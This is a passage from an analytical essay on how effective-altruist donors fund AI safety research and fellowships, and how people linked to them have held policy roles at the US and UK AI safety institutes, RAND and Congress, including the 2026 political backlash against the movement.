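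Her map doesn't separate research from advocacy either. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Eva Roytburg, 2025) reports that it includes hundreds of entities, from university laboratories to nonprofits and blogs. The total therefore combines funding for a laboratory that studies whether models deceive their testers with funding for a group that wants a moratorium. Anyone worried about who would write safety standards needs to know how much went to such laboratories, because they train the people who could judge a model.

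David Sacks used the map in November 2025 to argue that donors had bought Americans' distrust of AI. He cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap is real, but the polls don't show what caused it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, replied in Roytburg's article that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. Spending also doesn't guarantee an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all of the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube videos in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while one video it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million.

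There is better evidence of influence on policy. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, credited most of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks to "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice and chip export controls. As a grantmaker, he has reason to think well of this kind of work, but critics who say that the community has shaped policy can quote one of its main funders in support.

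Some larger totals seem to count money that has little to do with AI. The Bull Moose Project, an American conservative group, says that a network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in public pledges, according to a New York Post report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated the same $37.8 billion as the value of pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give 80% of their wealth to charity, which could include causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets. The $5.9 billion is also more than Tuna and Moskovitz had given to all causes by late 2025, which Forbes India's *Change agents* put at a little over $4 billion, with the largest share going to global health.

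### How people enter the field

Donors also influence who becomes an expert. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field's growth from a few private donors around 2000 to the centre of AI policy. At first, no university taught the subject, so funders had to back people without the usual credentials. They paid for online courses, for forums where people shared research without formal peer review, and for programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for six months. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given a total of $330 million, less than Coefficient committed in August 2026 alone.

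Campos founded an AI safety nonprofit, so the chapter's criticism comes partly from inside the field. He and Schiff conclude that the money allowed Open Philanthropy to express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels.

Coefficient's funding could take a student today from a first interest in AI safety to a research job. She might join a university group supported by Kairos, which said on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. She could then take a course at BlueDot Impact and apply to it for up to $200,000 while changing careers. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 and later handed it Coefficient's own career-grant programme. After that she might work at Redwood Research, for which Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years, or at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is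 due $68 million over three years. Others go into government, some through the Horizon fellowship.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the AI safety community sustains itself. "Epistemic culture" is a sociological term for the habits by which a field decides what it knows. The paper describes four practices: building a community online through forums and career advice, forecasting AI's progress, writing research papers, and running prize competitions. In the researchers' account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, someone might read a forecast on a forum, take advice to work on the problem it describes, and later write a paper that makes the forecast seem more credible. According to a summary on Princeton CITP's website for a talk Ahmed gave there, the culture also fuses moral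 convictions with claims to knowledge.

The paper closely describes one community and deliberately does not examine parallel ones in depth, so it can't be used to judge whether AI safety is unusually inward-looking. Cancer researchers also have their own conferences, prizes and mentors, and most of them share a commitment to reducing the harm cancer does.

AI safety researchers mostly co-author papers with one another, but so do researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as bias. *Mind the Gap!* (Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure would be about half if the two groups were equal in size and people picked co-authors at random. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85%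 of the links between the fields, so the contact depends on a few people. Conference papers may understate the separation, because much safety research appears only on forums.

Recruiters have a reason to look for people who resemble them. *Why field builders need more skin in the game*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that someone who brings in two others like themselves has doubled their impact. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt makes the harsher accusation that effective altruism's leaders used global poverty to attract recruits they meant to steer towards AI. Her evidence includes old forum posts, a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, and a complaint from Sam Hilton, a former community organiser, that his careers adviser seemed to have a hidden agenda to push him into AI.

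The posts do show that several prominent members ranked AI above poverty and thought saying so would be bad publicity. It is less clear that they were deceiving anyone, since the donations to fight poverty were real. A 2017 survey that Weiss-Blatt cites found that members often began with poverty and moved to other causes as they learned more, which would also happen if the arguments for those causes were good.

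Few people who hear the arguments about AI and find them weak will spend years becoming expert in evaluating models. Agreement among those who do become experts is therefore partly a result of selection, and would be even if the money came from many unconnected donors.

### What the money can and cannot explain

Funding decisions are more concentrated than the number of donors suggests, because the same people often advise several donors. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has helped choose SFF's grants three times, is also one of fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give about $45 million in its first round. Oliver Habryka, who announced Lightcone Commons, is another of its evaluators and has also helped choose SFF's grants. Mowshowitz warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that SFF's recommenders have too little time to investigate every promising application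 and must rely on rules of thumb. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Such quick decisions probably favour applicants the judges already know.

Dependence also gives a donor power over what grantees say. In October 2026 SFF publicly withdrew a grant recommendation because it found the recipient's statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Whatever the statements were, other grantees can see that their income depends partly on what they say in public.

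One reply is that hardly anyone else would have funded the work. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP interviewed for Khaleej Times, said that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even today. The history supports him in part, since Tuna and Moskovitz gave $1 million to reduce AI risk about a decade ago, when few foundations had heard of the problem. This explains how funding became concentrated without a plot, but it doesn't make today's researchers less dependent on a few funders.

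A stronger reply is that accepting a grant does not determine what a researcher concludes. Open Philanthropy helped fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and whose members think that making advanced AI safe is extremely hard. It also supported people close to Holden Karnofsky, who thought the problem more tractable. Campos and Schiff report that the community still disagrees about whether to seek a pause and whether OpenAI and Anthropic have done more good than harm. Some members think Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI sped up the technology they fear. In a discussion under *Where I am donating in 2024*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, one donor agreed that Open Philanthropy refused to fund the most effective strategies, so its support for a group was weak evidence against donating to that group.

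The donors' financial interests don't predict their causes very well either. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) describes Tallinn as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Yet his published priorities include speed limits on training, committees that could veto the release of large models, and a global off-switch, all of which could cost Anthropic money. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their own Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest.

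Nearly all the grantees believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. That belief doesn't settle whether a particular model should go ahead, since Anthropic's founders hold it and so do people who want to shut the company down. The donors' wealth doesn't show that the belief is false.

Safety research is also getting money from other sources, though much of it comes from the AI industry. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing time that it values at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. American public agencies now offer about $1.5 million per university team for a year's work on problems such as interpreting and controlling models. If the OpenAI Foundation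 gives as much as Manifund expects, it will be the second-largest donor in the field. A researcher who replaced a Coefficient grant with one from the foundation would depend on a large shareholder in OpenAI rather than on Moskovitz.

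## Donor-funded staff in Washington and the political campaign against them

Much of the American evidence for the Placement premise, that AI safety experts hold or would hold the posts that matter, comes from Brendan Bordelon's late 2023 articles in Politico, where he covered technology lobbying. Senators and conservative newspapers have made similar complaints ever since.

### The Horizon fellows

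Bordelon's first article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. This nonprofit recruits people who know about AI or biotechnology, trains them in policy work and places them in government offices or think tanks. Bordelon found current and former Horizon fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Others worked at two research organisations that advise the government, the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Fortune (2023), summarising the article, said that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows.

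The funding is easy to verify. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2,869,940 for that year's cohort, which went to individual fellows, some of their host organisations and running costs. Horizon listed its fellows on its website. Fortune called the influence covert, which is hard to reconcile with a public grant record, though a voter who rang a senator's office would probably not have learned who was paying the person working on AI.

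What the fellows did is less clear. Open Philanthropy's description of the programme mentioned drafting legislation and educating members of Congress, and photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed meeting on AI that senators held with technology executives in September 2023. Bordelon wrote that fellows appeared to be directly involved in writing AI bills. This is a reasonable inference, because congressional fellows often do such work, but neither the description nor the photographs show that any fellow worked on a particular clause.

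He also described the fellows as part of a network that was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, possibly at the expense of present ones. Testing that claim requires knowing what the same offices would have done without a fellow. Members of Congress who already worry about catastrophic risk may be the most likely to ask for one.

Horizon defended the programme as "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and said it does not screen applicants for ideology, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows.

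These are good answers to the suggestion that the donor gave the fellows orders, but they don't address self-selection. People who want to spend a year on AI policy have often come through courses and student groups that the same donor supports, so Horizon could ignore ideology when choosing fellows and still end up with a fairly uniform group. The effect on staffing also outlasts the grant. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, would count that as success. He told Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that Horizon "builds pipelines into public service" for people who work on new technology.

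### How outsiders come to work in government

Congress does not generally let private donors pay for its official work, because a rich supporter could otherwise fund a friendly member's staff. Fellowships are an exception. House ethics guidance permits them when the programme mainly educates the fellow, but offices should not assign duties that would benefit the sponsor beyond that education. In the Senate, fellows on long placements agree to follow the chamber's code of conduct, and their supervisors must disclose who pays the fellows.

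These rules are harder to apply to a fellow who is helping with an AI bill and whose sponsor wants strict AI laws than to an engineer on loan from Boeing, who should stay away from aircraft contracts. The fellow's sponsor makes no money from the bill but may get a law it wants. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told reporters that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He described the arrangement as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress. That overstates it, because Horizon is not an AI company, though Open Philanthropy's main donor did own part of one.

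The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow employees from universities and nonprofits. An assignment lasts up to two years, the parties can extend it by another two, and they negotiate who pays. The federal conflict-of-interest law bars borrowed staff from taking part in specific matters that affect their own finances or their home employer's, but it does not cover the finances of that employer's donors.

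Critics have emphasized this gap most in the case of Ben Buchanan, a CSET researcher who later became President Biden's special adviser on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) shows from government records how he got his first White House job. Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought Buchanan in under the Act. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. At about the time the two men entered government, Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Buchanan then helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic in 2025 urged the Trump administration to keep.

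Some steps in this argument are weak. The same records show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary but that the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers paid for his White House work. Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the first controls, and shows that the company liked the policy, not that it had asked for it. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said that he had obeyed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and his senior staff, and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

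Fellowships of this kind are much older than Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) describes a newer programme, TechCongress, which has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. Its founder, a former House staffer, copied the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health fellowships after finding himself "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up". The Johnson foundation's wealth came from shares in Johnson & Johnson, which sells drugs and medical devices, so those earlier fellowships also had a donor with a financial interest in their subject.

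In December 2023 Bordelon reported that AI companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia, were also helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices, through the AAAS. Anyone who objects to Horizon's fellows on principle has more reason to object to these, because their sponsors would have to obey the resulting laws. But the company-funded programme had several competing sponsors, while Horizon's first cohort depended on one.

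### RAND, the executive order and the NIST grant

Matheny left the White House in 2022 to run RAND. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including how they protected it and its safety test results. Bordelon reported in December that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. He cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. He also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

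The grants are documented, and the recording is good evidence that RAND staff contributed to the order. Bordelon also suggests that the donor's priorities shaped the order, but infers this from the resemblance between them. The resemblance is real, but officials could have arrived at a reporting rule without RAND, because the leading AI companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share information about risks.

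RAND's replies did not rule out its involvement in the executive order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes its spokesman Jeffrey Hiday as saying that RAND exists to conduct research on critical topics and share it. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which may well be true even if his colleagues had one. In 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND asking about its part in the order and about its previous involvement in what he called the administration's "censorship agenda", a subject that had little to do with AI safety.

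In December 2023 Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee made a more substantial criticism in another letter, to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. They were worried that NIST would award grants for AI safety research without a proper competition. They complained that findings in the field were often self-referential and had not benefited from outside experts' criticism. They did not name RAND, but Politico reported that NIST planned to give it one of the grants.

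This is one of the few criticisms in the affair that concern the quality of the experts' work. Having a Horizon fellow on the House Science Committee's staff did not prevent it. Bordelon had listed the committee among Horizon's placements two months earlier.

### Paul Christiano and the complaints of 2024

In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the new institute. He had worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and had then founded the research group that METR grew out of. In a 2023 podcast he had estimated a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. He is the best American example for the Placement premise, because he held the kind of beliefs critics describe and his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models.

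VentureBeat had reported in March, when his appointment was still only expected, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over it. Its anonymous sources said the staff feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Because the sources were anonymous, it is hard to know how many people felt this way. But if the report is right, the objection came from career scientists who work on measurement and had no obvious stake in faster AI development.

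Christiano's post gave him no power to stop a company from releasing a model. The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them, and published the results afterwards. If the results had alarmed him, he could have told the companies and his superiors.

That year Cruz also argued, in letters to federal agencies quoted by the Washington Examiner, that borrowed AI staff might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". The funders he meant were mainly large AI companies, so his complaint was more about protection of incumbents than ideology. In November he asked the attorney general whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, should have registered as a foreign agent. American law requires registration from those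 who do political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of someone abroad. Cruz's request is not evidence that GovAI did so. GovAI remains active in Washington, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents the people it hosted there from June to August.

The Washington Examiner covered Horizon again in 2025 and reported that Matheny had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. This is further evidence that people at the donor, the think tanks and the fellowship know one another.

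### The institute after Biden

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that censorship and regulation had gone on too long "under the guise of national security". According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, CAISI's job under Trump's AI plan was to work with American developers to protect the private sector from security risks such as hackers.

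The fight over its leadership came in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided on a different course while he was still being taken on. However, the Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Hill, as relayed in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, reported that he had been in the job for four days.

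None of these accounts mentions effective altruism. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government because it would not let the military use its models for some purposes. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company's technology over the dispute, a decision Anthropic is challenging in court. Burns may have lost his post because of his former employer's dispute rather than his beliefs.

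His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had no such ties. But Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported his departure in July, three months after he started. NIST's director has been acting head since then. That summer the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while it carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

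By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Some Republicans want CAISI to be stronger. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina told the administration that the capacity to evaluate and monitor frontier AI would become more critical. But the officials he was writing to had other disputes. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a struggle over AI that summer between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, neither of whom comes from the AI safety community.

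### Did these staff ever set a binding criterion?

Critics can point to four measures in which people from the community, or from organisations it funded, had some part.

| Measure | Connection | What it required | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, 2022 | Buchanan helped to design them | Exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China | Binding; the Trump administration dropped a later, broader version |
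| Reporting rule in Biden's order, 2023 | RAND staff reportedly helped to draft it | Developers had to report on their largest models | Binding; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Draft guidance on misuse, 2024 | The AI Safety Institute wrote it while Christiano was there | Nothing; developers could follow it or not | Voluntary |
| Testing agreements, 2024 onwards | The institute negotiated and carried them out | Nothing by law; developers agreed to give access | Voluntary, and still in use |

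None of these is an acceptable-risk threshold. The export controls were binding, but they governed who could buy chips, not whether an American company's model was safe. The reporting rule came closest, since it set a numerical threshold, had legal effect and applied to the models that worry safety researchers most. But it only required companies that crossed the threshold to submit information, and they did not need anyone's approval before going ahead.

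In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license advanced models, but their plan never became law, so no American official has yet had the power to reject a model as unsafe. The record therefore can't show how a safety researcher would use that power.

The Trump administration itself came closest to an affirmative safety requirement in Washington. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears of AI-assisted hacking, the White House considered requiring government approval before models were released. Encode AI, an advocacy group, quotes Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, as saying that future models might be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Fortune (2026) called the change of direction a "head-spinning policy pirouette". Officials had removed Burns only a few weeks earlier,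 so it would be hard to attribute their interest in licensing to effective altruists on the staff rather than to fear of cyberattacks.

In the end the administration kept to voluntary measures. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that CAISI had added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it would test before release. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

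Hassett's idea does, however, give the critics some support. If the order had gone ahead, someone would have had to decide what "proven safe" meant. The Commerce Department's first choice to run the testing centre was a former Anthropic researcher, even though the administration had every reason to look elsewhere. The department may not have checked his background. It may also have wanted someone with inside knowledge of the newest models, and most such people have worked for a handful of companies. This is weak evidence for the "would hold" half of the Placement premise, but it is stronger than anything in the record of the fellowships.

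### The campaign of autumn 2026

Attacks on effective altruism grew quickly after 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, by DataRepublican, is a participant's account of what followed. Coxon's post drew 170 million views, and right-wing users asked whether it was part of a campaign. They began tracing the funding of METR and other nonprofits, and kept finding effective altruists. A few days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and other AI executives agreed with him.

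The administration then took up the theme. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, blamed the push for AI safety on a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI czar in March but still advised him, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations lobbying for regulation that would weaken the United States. Trump said the idea of an AI takeover was a hoax. Forlini reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission". He seems to have been referring to the dispute with Anthropic. Outside the government, Yáñez-Richards reports, Palantir's chief technology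 officer, Shyam Sankar, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

The memo about the "AI-doom pipeline" began circulating in the White House in the week of 21 September. AFP, in an article carried by Khaleej Times, calls it "a White House memo", which suggests an official document. Curi and Caputo report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. Their account is more reliable because they had the document and spoke to people close to the administration. On that account, the memo is evidence of what Trump's allies wanted him to think rather than a statement of government policy.

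According to the memo, effective altruism puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network and calls their connections "The Anthropic knot". It also mentions abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but doesn't attribute these causes to Dario Amodei. Some effective altruists do hold some of the views the memo describes. But people with those views can still read a test result correctly, so the memo's complaints about values matter to safety standards only if those values would change a verdict.

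The Stanford Review makes a more relevant complaint, that the calls for a slowdown were coordinated. It reports that two nonprofits with ties to EA donors gave organisational support to a July open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Most open letters have an organiser, and the employees who signed this one presumably knew what they were signing. The letter shows that the community can campaign, but the decision it sought to influence belongs to the government.

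Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, at first took the Defense Department's post for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asks how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency can oppose effectiveness. He cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends, more than $2.6 billion so far, will save over 340,000 lives. The estimate is a strong defence of the movement's charitable work, but it doesn't help much with AI, where nobody can count the lives saved. Singer accepts that the movement's concern with AI is what provoked the administration.

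Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He said the movement could explain them better and saw the attention as a chance to open up. Anthropic has mostly tried to distance itself from the label. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and helps write the principles for its Claude models, has said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization".

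### What the loss of favour implies

*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial that the Hindustan Times reprinted, describes the Pentagon's attacks as a sign of the movement's influence. That is partly right, because officials seldom bother with a movement that nobody listens to. But politicians also attack groups because they are unpopular and can't do much in return, so the volume of abuse is a poor measure of power. The same editorial remarks that critics find it "easier to play the nerd than the ball", and Axios' sources said that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil.

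The events of 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that effective altruists run AI policy in Washington now. A community that controlled American policy would not have lost the reporting rule in a day and a sympathetic director in four days, and it would presumably have kept the government's testing centre publishing. These events are weaker evidence about 2021 to 2024, when people with ties to the movement had real influence on at least two binding measures, although Biden and his appointees made the decisions.

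Opponents of regulation also have money. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes an industry lobbying effort in 2025 that included $100 million political committees, about 35 times what Open Philanthropy spent on the 2022 fellowship. This comparison makes the safety side look more outmatched than it is, because election spending and staff salaries serve different purposes and Anthropic also funds political groups. An expert on a congressional committee's staff may also have more influence than her salary suggests if nobody else in the office understands the subject.

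The loss of favour is also unlikely to be permanent. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. The new committee chairs will need staff who understand AI, and Horizon's former fellows are still in Washington.

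The treatment of CAISSI shows that the White House can also influence an agency. Critics told the Associated Press that it might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Congress could guard against this by giving the centre's director a fixed term and limiting the president's power to dismiss him, if the courts allowed it. The same protection would make it harder to remove a director who refused to approve anything.

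## The British government's turn to AI safety and the institute it built

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been more stable than its American counterpart. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded it in 2023, and his Labour successors Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham have kept it. That makes Britain a better place than the United States to test the Placement premise, that committed experts hold the jobs of writing and applying the criteria.

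### How Sunak's policy changed

In March 2023 Sunak's government published a white paper on AI that, as Politico noted, described existential risk only as "high impact, low probability". By September Sunak was raising that risk in speeches, had announced an international summit on AI safety, and had a taskforce with £100 million to spend. Politico reported that month that people linked to EA had helped bring about the change.

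Its main example was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In April he had warned in the Financial Times that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy humanity, and in June he became the taskforce's chair. Ministers had originally intended the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability, and the emphasis on safety came with Hogarth. Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit for Sunak, told an effective altruism (EA) conference in London that people who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government. The taskforce's job advertisement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who described himself as "EA-adjacent" and had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, joined as a researcher. Three of the four partner organisations the taskforce announced in September, including ARC Evals (now METR), had received money from EA donors.

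Politico also found that two think tanks with EA links, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had worked with staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on a paper that discussed licensing the most powerful models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience presented the paper in Downing Street to the prime minister's special advisers. Licensing was the closest thing in the British case to an affirmative safety requirement, but Sunak's government did not adopt it.

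A spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced the government's AI policy and said Clifford was "not part of the core" movement. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said the think tanks had been petitioning ministers for years and he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. His colleague Luke Kemp had expressed reservations about sending staff from these organisations into government, because he thought people so closely connected to the AI companies could not be trusted to regulate them fairly.

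The government did shift its emphasis towards safety after the white paper, as Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible for AI, acknowledged in evidence published by UK Parliament, though he maintained that only the paper's tone had neglected the subject. The cause of the shift is harder to establish. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers in "a state of panic" that June, after the statement on extinction risk appeared. Politico's explanation could also be true, because the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. But that funding does not explain why Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the three leading laboratories signed. Hogarth had also published his views before Sunak's government appointed him, so the government made its own choice to hire someone with those views, even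 if the idea came from his friends.

Some of Politico's sources made a different accusation from the one American critics make. Andrea Miotti of the safety company Conjecture, who wanted stricter rules, said that mixing with the laboratories had made this branch of the movement "very subservient to the AI companies".

### The quarrel over Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the government confined it to "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general models. Wired called it a "doom-obsessed mess" in a headline. Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the design behind today's language models and runs the AI company Cohere, told the Guardian existential risk deserved study but that debating it could distract politicians from immediate dangers such as misinformation. More than a hundred trade unions, charities and campaign groups complained in an open letter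 that the summit had marginalised the people AI affected most.

A House of Lords committee took up the criticism in early 2024. It found the government too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and, according to the Society for Computers and Law, warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture by large technology firms. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reports that the committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and wanted more attention to cyberattacks, terrorism and child abuse material.

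These complaints are about the choice of subject, and Heather Douglas allows values a direct role in that choice. They support the accusation that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Nobody at Bletchley was asked to assess a model, and the complaints do not show that anyone at the taskforce would misjudge one.

### Who runs the institute

Sunak used the summit to turn the taskforce, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, into the AI Safety Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its leaders have come from two rather different backgrounds.

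| Leader | Post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair from 2023 | Investor in Anthropic, Conjecture and other AI companies |
| Oliver Ilott | First director | Senior civil servant |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director until August 2026 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Henry de Zoete | Director from August 2026 | Ministerial adviser and start-up founder |
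| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer from August 2026 | Civil servant on the Covid and Ukraine taskforces |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Co-founder of GovAI, then governance lead at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director | Researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Oxford neuroscientist who also worked at Google DeepMind |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Oxford professor of machine learning |

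The research directors are those that the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* listed in early 2025. The institute's directors have mostly been administrators. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* took Beaumont's appointment as a sign that the institute was making national security its focus. But his successor, Henry de Zoete, had been involved in the policy of 2023. He was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024, led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes him mainly as a technology adviser and founder of a company that helped people with their household bills. Burnikell was the original taskforce's head of safety and later ran its successor's research unit, according to his official biography,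 *Nate Burnikell*.

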